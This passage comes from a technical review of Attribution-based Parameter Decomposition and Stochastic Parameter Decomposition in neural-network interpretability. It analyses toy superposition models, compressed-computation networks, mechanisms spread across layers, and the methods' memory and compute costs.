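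This could happen, but it's unlikely to be the main cause. On the idealised pentagon, two active features produce a false output of this kind only if they aren't neighbours and their values add up to more than 1.13. That happens on about 0.4% of inputs, whereas the size penalty applies every time APD selects a component. The SPD results are also evidence against it, because Bushnaq and colleagues trained SPD to reproduce the outputs of the same kind of network, interference included, and its pieces hardly shrank. They attribute the shrinkage in APD to the conflict between faithfulness and simplicity, which fits the steps above. However, SPD changed several other things too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The milder shrinkage in the larger APD model doesn't settle the matter either, since Braun and colleagues also used a different $p$ and different loss weights there. Varying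 only the weight on the simplicity loss would be a better test.

SPD still has some shrinkage, but it affects the numbers that estimate how necessary each piece is. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because a value of 0.95 instead of 1 means only that training may scale the piece down by anywhere from 0 to 5%.

### An identity matrix in the middle

Filan worried that the toy model tests APD's ability to find representations more than its ability to find mechanisms. Each expected component stands for one feature, much like an entry in a dictionary of activations. Sharkey shared the worry and suggested putting an identity matrix or a rotation between the compression and the expansion. This step would be a mechanism that didn't belong to any one feature, because every active feature would pass through it.

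Bushnaq and colleagues ran the identity version,

$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b).$$

For the small model, the correct decomposition has five rank-one components for $W$ and one rank-two component for $I$. Since SPD's components have rank one, it should use two for $I$, for a total of seven. In the larger model, it should use 40 for $W$ and ten for $I$.

SPD found the expected number of pieces in both models. For the columns of $W$, its direction score was 1.000 in both, and its length ratios were 0.992 and 1.031. The small model's two pieces for $I$ summed to the identity, and the remaining pieces for that matrix had negligible weight.

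The earlier pentagon argument about feature splitting applies to an actual network here, because the inputs to $I$ lie along the pentagon's five arrows. SPD found only two pieces even though more were available, as Braun and colleagues' claim about feature splitting predicts. This evidence is limited because it concerns only linear maps of two and ten dimensions, and a stronger test would also vary the number of available pieces.

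The evidence also comes from SPD, although Braun and colleagues originally made the claim about APD. Bushnaq and colleagues say that APD fails to find the right mechanisms in this model, but they give no scores for it. APD could have split the identity, merged it with columns of $W$, or failed to converge, so this result doesn't show that it suffers from feature splitting. In his interview with Filan, published the same month as the SPD paper, Sharkey said the team had probably tried APD on such a model but couldn't remember whether it had worked, though he thought it should.

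Gradient attributions may be part of the problem. With the correct components and an input that strongly activates one feature, the output depends on that feature's column twice and on $I$ only once. The attribution for $I$ is therefore half that for the feature's component, even though removing either would reduce the output to zero. When a batch has too few places for all the components it needs, APD will tend to drop the component for $I$ first. The sparse pass then has nothing to connect the compression to the expansion, so the minimality loss favours components that each contain part of $I$.

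## Results on compressed computation, and the dispute over the true mechanisms

The toy model of superposition stores more features than it has dimensions but computes very little with them. For their second experiment, Braun and colleagues trained a network to compute 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons. They called this "compressed computation" rather than "computation in superposition" because the existing term implies that the computation works only on sparse inputs. They suspected that their network depended less on sparsity, but they couldn't establish this.

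### The task and the network

Each input is a list of 100 numbers. Each number is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The network should return

$$y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i),$$

which doubles the positive numbers and leaves the negative ones alone.

The neurons don't receive the 100 numbers directly. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ gives each input its own direction of length 1 in a list of 1,000 numbers, called the residual stream. The 50 neurons read from this stream through a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and add their results back to it through $W_{\text{out}}$. The transpose of $W_E$ then turns the stream back into 100 outputs:

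$$\hat y = W_E^\top W_E\,x + W_E^\top W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}W_E\,x).$$

Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the first term returns roughly $x$ without using any neurons. The neurons only have to compute the ReLU part. APD decomposes $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ but not $W_E$.

A network that shared no neurons could use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. An active input is positive half the time, and the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the expected squared error on an ignored function is 1/6 when its input is active. Averaged over all 100 functions, the error is 0.0833 per active input. The trained network reaches about 0.06 and treats all 100 functions nearly alike, so each neuron seemed to help compute more than one function.

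The model doesn't compute the functions very accurately, though. When input 42 is 1 and the rest are zero, output 42 should be 2.0 but is about 1.6. The first term contributes exactly 1, because the direction has length 1, so the neurons contribute 0.6 instead of 1. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the squared-error loss. Scaling up $W_{\text{out}}$ would bring output 42 to 2.0, but it would also scale up whatever the shared neurons add to the other outputs.

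The APD paper's appendix also describes those other outputs as "close to 1.0", which is probably a slip for 0.0. Their inputs are zero, so their correct values are zero. If 99 outputs were each off by 1, the squared errors would add up to 99, while a network with no working neurons would have an error of about 1 on the same input. The trained network could not then have beaten the baseline.

### Which neurons compute which function

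To compare the components with the target network, Braun and colleagues needed to know which neurons serve each function. They defined a neuron's contribution to function $i$ as the product of two numbers, how strongly the neuron reads input $i$ and how strongly it writes to output $i$. For all 50 neurons at once, this is

$$\big(W_{E,i}^\top W_{\text{out}}\big)\odot\big(W_{\text{in}}W_{E,i}\big),$$

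where $W_{E,i}$ is input $i$'s direction in the residual stream and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A neuron that reads input 7 with strength 0.5 and writes to output 7 with strength 0.4 contributes 0.2 to function 7.

If input $i$ is 1 and the others are zero, only the neurons with a positive weight on that input fire. Under this definition, their contributions add up to exactly what the layer supplies to output $i$. For function 42, that total is about 0.6. In the trained network, several neurons contribute to each function, and every neuron is shared among several functions.

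### The components that APD found

Braun and colleagues started with 130 components to improve APD's chances of ending up with 100 useful ones. Components often "die" during training, meaning that no training input selects them any more. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component mostly used the same neurons for its function as the target network did.

The match wasn't perfect, and Braun and colleagues argue that it shouldn't be, because the target's contributions include interference from the mechanisms of other functions, which a component for one function ought to leave out. The components also showed the same shrinkage as in the toy model of superposition. Here they attribute much of it to batch top-k, for reasons related to the choice of $k$.

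The ablation test described earlier, which removes a random half of the components, gives more detail when run over the whole range of training inputs. The authors plotted histograms of each run's squared error against the target network's output, one for runs that kept the components for the active inputs and one for runs that removed them. Errors were much larger when those components were removed, as they should be if the components have specialised, but both histograms had two peaks.

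The peaks come from components that carry part of a second function. Suppose function B's own component supplies 80% of B's output, and a component that mainly serves function A supplies the other 20%. The correct output is 1, and only B is active:

| B's own component | A's component | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 1 | 0 |
| kept | removed | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| removed | kept | 0.2 | 0.64 |
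| removed | removed | 0 | 1 |

The test treats A's component as irrelevant to B and removes it about half the time. The errors therefore form two groups both when B's own component is kept and when it is removed. If every component served only one function, each histogram would have a single peak, perhaps a broad one.

Such leftovers matter in practice because deleting A's component to remove function A would also damage function B. Someone who knew only the component's main role could not predict this.

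### Two ways to choose k badly

Braun and colleagues set $k$, the average number of components per example, to 1.28. On average, only one of the 100 inputs is active in each example, but they chose a value above 1 so that a batch would almost never contain more active inputs than places for components.

With $k = 1.28$, most batches have more slots for active components than they need, and APD has to fill them all. For some functions, it learned to spread the computation over several components. With only one component allowed per input, the error was small for most functions but large for a sizeable minority. Functions with larger errors had also used more components when the number wasn't restricted to one.

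With $k = 1$, fewer functions were spread out in this way, but more components carried two complete functions. At this setting, about half of all batches contain more active inputs than places, which rewards merging.

The surplus at $k = 1.28$ may have been larger than necessary. The APD paper gives a batch size of 256 in its analysis of $k$ but 2,048 in its list of training settings. In a batch of 256, the number of active inputs averages 256 with a standard deviation of about 16, so the 327 places provided by $k = 1.28$ leave a margin of 4.5 standard deviations. In a batch of 2,048, the average is 2,048 and the standard deviation is about 45, so the 2,621 places leave a margin of nearly 13 standard deviations. With the larger batch, $k = 1.1$ would have been enough to give the original margin. If 2,048 is the correct batch size, some of the spreading might have been avoidable.

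Preliminary work by Braun and colleagues suggested that different settings, a different loss or limiting each component to rank one would also help. A rank-one limit does stop a component from fully carrying two functions, since each of its matrices can read only one direction. The limit would also have settled in advance a question they later reopened, because a rank-one component can't contain the whole of $W_{\text{out}}$.

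### One output mechanism or a hundred?

APD split $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by function. Each of its 100 main components contained a part of $W_{\text{in}}$ that carries one input to the neurons and a part of $W_{\text{out}}$ that carries the neurons' response to one output.

Using SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues got the same answer as APD for $W_{\text{in}}$, with 100 rank-one pieces, one per function. But SPD used only 50 pieces for $W_{\text{out}}$, and an input with a single active function required many of them at once. They concluded that the 50 pieces together form one rank-50 component, which is the entire matrix. On this account, the network has 100 separate mechanisms for bringing inputs to the neurons and a single shared one for bringing the results back. They say they were originally unsure which answer to expect, but now believe that APD's split of $W_{\text{out}}$ was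 a mistake caused by a bad choice of $k$.

The earlier trace argument for the identity matrix applies here with one extra step. $W_{\text{out}}$ has 50 columns and rank 50, so there is a matrix $L$ with $LW_{\text{out}} = I$, the $50 \times 50$ identity. Let $h_c$ be the neurons' activations when only function $c$ is active. If a piece $P_c$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is sufficient for that function, then $P_ch_c = W_{\text{out}}h_c$, so $LP_c$ maps $h_c$ to itself. The matrices $LP_c$ add up to $I$, so by the earlier result there can be only 50 such pieces if each has rank one. If a hundred rank-one pieces contributed equally, each could produce only half of its function's output.

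As before, higher-rank pieces avoid this limit but still can't meet the strict definition of "inactive", which would require $h_1, \dots, h_{100}$ to be linearly independent. That is impossible for 100 vectors in 50 dimensions, so $W_{\text{out}}$ has no exact decomposition into 100 mechanisms that each serve one function. $W_{\text{in}}$ doesn't have this problem, because its inputs are 100 independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional space.

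None of this shows what went wrong in the actual run, because APD's components only had to be approximately right. They could have been too small, and they did shrink. They could have had a rank above one, or relied on each other, and some functions did use several components. They could also have worked at full strength and leaked into each other. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a bound that puts a size on the leak. If a linear readout returns each of $F$ features at full strength from $d$ dimensions, the squared leak from one feature into another averages at least

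$$\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}.$$

For 100 functions and 50 neurons this is about 0.01, so a typical leak is a tenth of the full signal. The leak into any one output is small, but the 99 squared leaks add up to about 1, as much as the correct output.

The ablation test might not reveal a leak like this. If the 100 output pieces leaked by this minimum amount, and their leaks cancelled when all of them ran together, removing a random half would leave errors of about 5% of the correct signal on each output. Braun and colleagues saw the output change "only slightly" when they removed irrelevant components, which is compatible with errors of that size or with none. Plots of the outputs therefore can't settle the dispute. The ranks and sizes of APD's output pieces would be more informative.

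It also isn't clear that $k$ was the cause. If $W_{\text{out}}$ is one shared component, an input with one active function needs two components, one for the function and the shared one. If every active input needs its own component, the average over all examples, including the 37% in which nothing is active, is 1.63 components, which is more than $k = 1.28$. But the neurons hardly respond to negative inputs. If only positive inputs need components, the average is 0.89, and $k = 1.28$ is large enough to include the shared component.

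The simplicity loss also favours this split, because one active function uses a total rank of 2 with it, compared with 51 with a shared output component. APD penalises rank directly, and gradient attributions are its only means of detecting that the simpler-looking solution violates the strict definition. A larger $k$ alone might not have changed the result.

SPD can make the same error. When Bushnaq and colleagues made the penalty on necessary pieces too strong, SPD also split $W_{\text{out}}$ into roughly one piece per function. Its reconstruction errors were then much larger, which gives a researcher a way to notice the problem without knowing the right answer. As further evidence for their version, they report that SPD's pieces for $W_{\text{in}}$ matched the target's neuron contributions more closely than APD's components did, didn't carry parts of second functions, and shrank less.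 They also say that their version fits an unpublished mathematical theory better. The comparison of $W_{\text{in}}$ is good evidence that SPD is the better method, but it bears only indirectly on $W_{\text{out}}$, where the counting argument is stronger than any of the measurements.

### What the network had really learned

Both decompositions rested on the assumption that the network computes 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) argue against this in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which first appeared as a forum post in June 2025. Heimersheim, one of the paper's four authors, had also worked on APD.

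Their argument starts from the first term of the network's output, $W_E^\top W_E\,x$. The 100 random directions are only nearly perpendicular, so this term returns $x$ plus a little of every other input. Subtracting it from the correct answer gives what the neurons have to produce:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E .$$

So the neurons also have to clean up the noise from the embedding. The diagonal of $M$ is zero, and its other entries are random with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$. Bhagat and colleagues dropped the residual stream and trained a plain network with 50 neurons directly on this target. This network reproduced the original results, and they could change $M$ freely.

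With $M = 0$, the network has to compute only the 100 ReLUs. If it had a method for sharing neurons, this cleaner task should have been easier, but on sparse inputs it did no better than the baseline that ignores half the functions. When random noise replaced the noise from the embedding, the network beat the baseline again. The loss fell as the noise increased from zero until the entries of $M$ had a typical size of about 0.03, then rose.

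Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the noise merely helps training to find a good solution, which would then work without it. They trained a network with noise and then continued the training without it. The loss went straight back to the baseline level.

A rough estimate, which comes from neither paper, shows how a second task can make the first one easier. It assumes that one input is active at a time, and that the neurons respond in proportion to positive inputs and not at all to negative ones. The assumption about the neurons isn't far off, since Bhagat and colleagues found that the reading weights were mostly non-negative. For positive inputs, the network then acts as a single matrix of rank at most 50, and the matrix it should approximate is $I + M$.

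An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. With $M = 0$, all 100 eigenvalues are 1. A matrix of rank 50 can reproduce any 50 of the directions, and the choice makes no difference. It loses half the squared signal, so the loss is $\tfrac16 \times \tfrac12 = 0.0833$, exactly the baseline. With the embedding's noise, the eigenvalues of $I + M$ run from about 0.3 to 1.5. The network can keep the directions with the 50 largest eigenvalues and drop the others. The squares of the dropped eigenvalues average about 0.57 instead of 1, which reduces the loss on positive inputs to about $\tfrac16 \times 0.285$. On negative inputs the network leaves the noise uncorrected, which adds another $\tfrac16 \times 0.1$. The total is about 0.064, close to the trained network's 0.06.

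By the same estimate, the loss for symmetric noise is lowest when the entries of $M$ have a typical size of 0.028, near the turning point that Bhagat and colleagues measured. The estimate also explains why Braun and colleagues found that a narrow residual stream worked worse. With 100 dimensions instead of 1,000, the entries of $M$ would have a typical size of 0.1, far above the turning point.

The trained weights fit this account. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons read and write almost entirely within the 50 directions in which $M$ has positive eigenvalues. They also built a network without training, by factorising $M$. It beat the baseline but did worse than the trained network, and its weights looked different. Their title includes "probably" because they hadn't fully worked out what the trained network does.

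Bhagat and colleagues' experiments also resolve the puzzle about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, but Bhagat and colleagues tested each one over a range of sparsities and found two distinct solutions. Networks trained with each input active up to about 5% of the time learned the solution described above, which does well on sparse inputs and worse on dense ones. Networks trained with each input active at least 20% of the time computed half the functions with a single neuron each and mostly ignored the others. They still beat the baseline on dense inputs by adding a roughly constant amount to the outputs they ignored. Each solution does well in its own range, so testing only at the training sparsity makes the two look like one solution that works at every sparsity.

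### A known answer that wasn't known

Braun and colleagues presented the network as one whose true mechanisms they knew: 100 functions sharing 50 neurons. It turned out to be mostly a linear map onto 50 favoured directions, with the ReLUs separating positive inputs from negative ones. The critique therefore changes what the experiment tested, but it doesn't make the decomposition wrong, because APD is meant to decompose whatever network it is given.

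This makes the 100 components for $W_{\text{in}}$ less impressive. Sparse inputs along 100 independent directions are enough to justify splitting a matrix by input, as with the columns of $W$ in the toy model of superposition. The split would be the same whether the neurons computed 100 functions or passed on a compressed copy of the inputs. The result is therefore not good evidence that APD can separate computations that share neurons, although APD did have to find the directions in a 1,000-dimensional space and through neurons that many inputs share, which is harder than the earlier test. The shared output map that SPD found, however, suits this kind of network well.

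Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran a better test in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual stream's contribution, so that the target is exactly $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, so a network that ignores half the functions incurs a high loss. With squared error, their network learned 50 functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. Borobia and colleagues report a similar contrast in a set of 400 small networks of various sizes. Networks trained on the fourth power spread their features almost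 as evenly as the bound on leakage allows, while those trained on squared error fell far short of that bound.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the new network operates. Each function has a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A positive input excites the neurons in its codeword with weights of about 0.34 and slightly inhibits the others with weights of about −0.02, so the ReLU sets the others to zero. The output matrix decodes the codeword. To check this, they took the activations that one function produced and placed them on another function's neurons. In every pair they tried with codewords of equal length, the second function had the strongest output. A network rebuilt from the list of codewords and three numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

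This mechanism suggests what a decomposition should find, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim don't spell it out. $W_{\text{in}}$ should again split into 100 pieces, one per function. The output matrix still can't split into 100, but it needn't be a single component. When one positive input is active, about 44 of the 50 neurons are silent, and removing any combination of their columns from the output matrix doesn't change the network's output. When a given neuron is active, any other given neuron is active only about one time in five, too rarely to justify merging the two under the description-length rule with the settings used earlier. The output matrix should therefore probably split into 50 pieces, one per neuron. APD would have to split one matrix by function and the next by neuron, which would be harder because it joins parts of both matrices into one component. Ferreira da Silva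 and Heimersheim plan to use the network to test APD, SPD and other methods.

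## Mechanisms spread over several layers

The 50-neuron network had a single layer of neurons, but larger networks seem to spread some of their computations over several layers. Sharkey told Filan that this applies especially to networks with a residual stream, where a computation doesn't have to be completed within one layer.

An APD component can describe a computation spread over several layers because it contains a matrix for every weight matrix in the network. Suppose two layers together compute function 7, with the first adding 0.4 to the output and the second adding 0.2. One component can hold the relevant part of both layers' weights, and running that component alone gives the full 0.6.

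The rest of APD needs no change either. The attribution formula adds up the effects of all the component's weights, across all layers, before squaring. Both halves of function 7 therefore share one attribution, and APD selects or drops them together. If they were in separate components, they would take up two of the places that $k$ allows. The simplicity loss is the same for one component or two, as long as both run, because it is summed matrix by matrix. With 200 components, joining the halves reduces the ideal description length by $\log_2 200 = 7.6$ bits each time the function is active.

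A method that decomposes one layer at a time produces a separate list of parts for each layer, with nothing to connect them. Two layers with 100 parts each have 10,000 possible pairs, and someone has to find the right ones afterwards. Each part also appears to perform its function poorly, because it produces only some of the output. Crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders, partly avoid this by training on the activations of several layers at once, so they can find a representation that spans layers. But Braun and colleagues object that crosscoders, like other sparse autoencoders, don't immediately suggest how to divide the weights.

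### Two layers of 25 neurons

To test APD on more than one layer, Braun and colleagues kept the task of computing 100 functions with 50 neurons but put 25 neurons in each of two layers. The second layer reads the residual stream after the first has added to it:

$$r = W_Ex + W^{1}_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W^{1}_{\text{in}}W_Ex), \qquad \hat y = W_E^\top\big(r + W^{2}_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W^{2}_{\text{in}}r)\big).$$

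APD decomposed the four matrices other than $W_E$. It started with 200 components instead of 130, which allowed 100 to die, and trained for 10,000 steps instead of 40,000.

APD again found components that each computed one function, now using neurons from both layers. The neurons that contributed most to a function in the target network were mostly the ones that function's component used. Removing random halves of the components also gave similar results to before, and the output changed little when the component for the active function stayed in place.

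The measure of neuron contributions is a little less exact here, because it leaves out what the first layer has already added. If the first layer adds 0.3 to function 7, the second layer's neurons respond to a signal of roughly 1.3 instead of 1. This shouldn't affect the comparison much, since the same measure applies to both the target and the components.

The decomposition had more faults than in the one-layer case. More components carried two functions, and some functions still needed several components. Lowering $k$ from 1.28 to 1 brought the same trade-off as with one layer, less spreading but more merging. (The text of the appendix prints the lower value as 1.28, but the figure it refers to shows 1.)

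The experiment also tests only one way of using several layers. Each function needs just one ReLU, so the layers can work in parallel, each adding part of the answer. A language model presumably also has mechanisms in which a later layer depends on an earlier layer's result. To find those, APD would have to handle the cross terms that arise when one part of a component feeds into another, and this task requires little of that.

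### Limiting each matrix to rank one

Braun and colleagues largely removed both faults by restricting every component to rank one within each layer's matrices. No component could then carry two complete functions. Almost all the functions that had depended on several components no longer did, even with $k$ left at 1.28.

The first improvement follows from the limit. The part of a component in $W^1_{\text{in}}$ could still read a blend of inputs 7 and 8, but it would then send the same pattern to the neurons for both. The limit may also explain why leftovers became rarer. A component for function 7 can no longer hold a small, correct piece of function 8 in the same matrix, because that would require a second direction.

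The rank limit doesn't prevent a component from mixing parts of different functions across layers. A component could read input 7 in the first layer and input 8 in the second, and still have rank one in every matrix. It would carry half of each function, and both functions would need a second component to supply the rest. A tight $k$ discourages this.

The result shows that much of the trouble came from giving components more freedom than they needed. Limiting that freedom is less useful as a general remedy, because Braun and colleagues knew what kind of component they were looking for. A component limited in this way couldn't represent a rotation of a plane or a shared output map.

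### Four functions built by hand

Braun and colleagues also built a two-layer network by hand, so that they would know which weights belonged to which mechanism. It takes a number $x$ between 0 and 5 and four control bits, each of which is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise. Each bit switches on one function of the form

$$F_i(x) = a_i\cos(b_ix + c_i) + d_i\sin(e_ix + f_i) + g_i,$$

with random coefficients, and the network outputs the sum of the functions that are on. Ten neurons approximate each function by straight segments. Their positions are random, so a function usually has neurons in both layers. No neuron serves two functions, which means that the right decomposition just sorts the neurons into four groups.

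This target network is the easiest for a person to decompose, but APD was particularly difficult to train on it. Minor changes to the settings made training diverge. The published result is, in the paper's words, "a cherry-picked example" from many runs with various numbers of layers and functions.

Even that run was only approximately right. With the selected components active, the network's output matched all four curves almost perfectly, and most of the weights in each component belonged to one function. But some components had weights where the target has none. One component was missing its output weights in the second layer and another was missing them in the first, apparently because those weights were in other components. A component without those weights can't use its neurons in that layer, so the matching output must come partly from somewhere else. The close match to the curves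 is therefore weak evidence that APD found the mechanisms, and a single chosen run doesn't show how often APD would come this close.

The paper suggests that the trouble may come from the network being built and not trained. Sharkey blamed gradient attributions when he spoke to Filan, and a simple calculation, which neither source gives, shows how they could fail here. Suppose each neuron computes

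$$\text{ReLU}\big(x - t + 10(\alpha - 1)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the control bit and $t$ is the point at which the neuron switches on. With $\alpha = 1$ this is $\text{ReLU}(x - t)$. With $\alpha = 0$ the quantity inside is about 10 lower, so the neuron stays off. Put all the weights for one function $F$ in a component, and leave the biases out, as APD does. When the function is on, the rate at which the output changes as the component grows is

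$$F(x) + (x + 10)\,F'(x),$$

where $F'(x)$ is the slope of the curve. The true effect of removing the component is just $F(x)$. At $x = 3$, suppose the curve has height 1. If its slope is 0.5, the estimated effect is 7.5. If its slope is $-1/13$, the estimate is zero, although the component supplies the whole output. APD would then have no reason to prefer the right component to one that does nothing.

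The actual network may use different weights, but the same problem arises whenever a large weight on the control bit offsets a large bias. In this example, including the biases in the component would fix the problem. The estimate would become $2F(x)$, which is too large by the same factor for every input and so preserves the ranking.

### The bias toward single layers

Braun and colleagues suggest that the output weights may also be misplaced because APD's simplicity loss favours components that stay in one layer. A computation that needs rank one in a single matrix counts as rank two when the network spreads it over two matrices.

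In the network built by hand, the total rank of a function's output weights depends on an arbitrary choice of which layers hold its neurons. The neurons read only $x$ and the control bits, and they write only to the final output, which no neuron reads. Moving a neuron from one layer to the other would therefore leave the network's output unchanged on every input. Yet a function's output weights have total rank one if its ten neurons are all in one layer, and rank two if they are split between both.

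In practice APD penalises sizes instead of ranks, which makes the penalty on isolated weights especially high. Suppose function A has nine neurons in the first layer and one in the second, function B has the reverse, and every output weight is 1. With $p = 1$, the setting used for this network, the penalty on a component's output weights in a layer is the length of the vector they form. For A's component, this is $\sqrt9 = 3$ in the first layer and 1 in the second. If A's single second-layer weight moves to B's component, A's penalty falls by 1, but B's rises only from 3 to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. If the two functions are equally common, the simplicity loss falls, even though the weight is now in the wrong component. The minimality loss counteracts this, because A's output is wrong without that weight, but with attributions as poor as those in the last example, it may not do so reliably.

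This explanation fits the pattern of errors that Braun and colleagues found, but they didn't test it. It depends on the layers and also on all the neurons writing to the same output, which lets the output weights of several functions share a component without raising its rank.

APD can still find components that span layers despite the bias, as it did in the two-layer experiment. A measure of simplicity without the bias would have to depend on what a component does, regardless of which matrices hold it.

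Braun and colleagues tentatively suggest looking to singular learning theory, which studies models whose weights can change in many ways without affecting their behaviour. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which is defined near a trained network using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the trained network's. As $\varepsilon$ gets smaller, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises with the square of a change in some weight, that weight can move only about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ either way, so it adds ½ to $\lambda$, while a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.

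Braun and colleagues have in mind a "weight-refined" version, which varies only some of the weights, holds the others fixed, and makes no reference to rank. In the hand-built network, moving a neuron to the other layer wouldn't change how the loss depends on its existing weights, so its coefficient would stay the same. They call the idea speculative, and turning it into a training loss would take more work. Estimating the coefficient usually means sampling many sets of nearby weights, which would be slow to repeat for every component during training.

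### Beyond two layers

Bushnaq and colleagues reported when they introduced SPD that APD struggled with networks of more than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings. They gave no scores for those attempts, so it isn't clear how the decompositions failed.

SPD succeeded on the two-layer network and on a three-layer network that computes 102 functions with 17 neurons in each layer. In both, SPD split the input matrices by function, and the pieces for each function used neurons in every layer. The output matrices again behaved as one shared component spread over all the layers, with rank 50 in the two-layer network and rank 51 in the three-layer network.

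The finding about the input matrices is better evidence for mechanisms that span layers than the finding about the output matrices. A piece in the first layer and a piece in the third are both necessary when, and only when, one particular input is active. The output pieces are necessary on every input, so grouping pieces that are necessary at the same time would put them in one component even if the layers had nothing else in common. There is still a reasonable case for treating them as one component, because the output matrices placed side by side form a single map from all the neurons to the residual stream.

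The results for both networks depended on the random seed, which sets the starting values, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that some starting values were unlucky. In the two-layer network, the pieces also gave the neurons slightly larger contributions than the target network did. The researchers couldn't explain this difference, which didn't appear with one layer or three.

SPD also keeps a form of the bias toward single layers. Its penalty counts every piece needed for an input, and each piece belongs to one matrix, so reading an input in three layers incurs three times the penalty of reading it in one. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that a piece could instead have rank one but span all the matrices, much like the rank-one components that worked well in APD.

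On the toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues could join the pieces from different layers by eye because they knew which pieces belonged to which function. On the language model, they used a grouping algorithm of their own, so whether a mechanism appears to span several layers depends partly on how the algorithm merges the pieces.

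## Computational cost, sensitivity to settings, and how later methods removed them

Two practical problems limited APD to toy networks. It uses far more memory and computation than ordinary training, and it finds the right components only after its settings have been tuned to the specific network. Later methods addressed both problems by replacing particular parts of APD, which helps show what caused them.

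### Memory

A component has one number for every weight that APD decomposes. In the one-layer network that computes 100 functions, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ contain 50,000 weights each, so each component has 100,000 numbers and all 130 have 13 million. APD can store slightly more than this because it represents each matrix as a sum of outer products. One outer product takes 1,000 + 50 = 1,050 numbers, and a full-rank matrix needs 50 of them. At full rank, the components take 13.65 million numbers, about 137 times the number of weights in the original matrices.

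Any laptop can hold that many numbers, but a larger network has larger components and probably more of them. Braun and colleagues think the number of components can't exceed roughly the number of weights, $N$, so in the worst case memory grows as $N^2$. That would be ten billion numbers for 100,000 weights and $10^{18}$ for a billion.

The one-layer network needed far fewer than 100,000 components, so the worst case is a poor estimate. The four-layer language model gives a more realistic one. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed matrices in it that contain 28.3 million weights. With 1,000 full-size components, APD would need to store 28.3 billion numbers, or 113 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. Training roughly quadruples this, because each number also needs a gradient and the two running averages kept by Adam, the optimiser that APD uses. A thousand components might also be too few,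 since the model turned out to use nearly 10,000 rank-one pieces, though some of those presumably belong together.

Braun and colleagues gave several reasons to expect that the method could be made to need less computation. The most important is that components probably don't need full rank. According to theories of computation in superposition, a network can hold many non-interfering components only if they have low rank or span few layers. A rank-one component of the one-layer network takes 2,100 numbers, compared with 105,000 for a full-rank one, so 130 rank-one components take 273,000. If some mechanisms have high rank, a later step might combine low-rank components to form them.

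They also suggested decomposing one layer at a time. In the worst case, splitting a network into ten equal layers would reduce the memory needed at any one time a hundredfold, since each layer has a tenth of the weights and a tenth of the components. But the method would no longer be able to find mechanisms that span layers, and finding them was one of the main reasons for working with the whole parameter vector.

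Their remaining argument is that sparse dictionaries might take even more compute than APD. Training a dictionary for one layer takes fairly little, but reverse-engineering a network would require one for every layer, plus some way to find the connections between them, and nobody knows in advance how large each dictionary should be. This may be right, but neither amount of compute was known, because APD had no efficient version at the time and nobody had reverse-engineered a whole network with dictionaries.

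### One backward pass per output

Gradient attributions need a separate backward pass for each of the network's outputs, and a backward pass takes roughly twice the computation of a forward pass. With 100 outputs, one APD training step therefore takes about as much computation as 204 forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary training step. The four-layer language model has an output for each of 50,277 words and word fragments, so the attributions for a single prediction would take about as much computation as 100,000 forward passes. A text of 512 tokens contains 512 such predictions.

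The random-sign technique mentioned earlier would reduce this to one backward pass, but a single draw of the signs gives a noisy answer. Suppose two components affect many outputs in unrelated ways, and the first has twice the attribution of the second. One draw would rank them in the wrong order about 30% of the time, and averaging the squares from ten draws would reduce this to about 2%. These estimates are not from the APD paper, and they treat the signed totals as draws from a bell curve. Components with nearly equal attributions would still swap ranks from step to step. Ten backward passes are still far fewer than 50,277, so this problem looks fixable, though the technique would not correct the errors in gradient attributions themselves.

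### The settings that worked

The APD paper's appendix lists the settings for each experiment. The weights on the losses appeared earlier, and these are the others:

| Target network | Components | Training steps | Batch size | $k$ | Average active features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | not given | 20,000 | 2,048 | 0.211 | 0.25 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 50 | 20,000 | 2,048 | 1 | 2 |
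| 100 functions, one layer | 130 | 40,000 | 2,048 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 100 functions, two layers | 200 | 10,000 | 2,048 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Network built by hand | 4 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 0.2217 | 0.2 |

The values of $k$ that worked range from half the average number of active features to 1.28 times it, although the average itself is the obvious choice. For the network built by hand, $k$ provides 2,217 places in a batch, where an average of 2,000 control bits are active. The margin is about five standard deviations, so almost no batch runs out of places.

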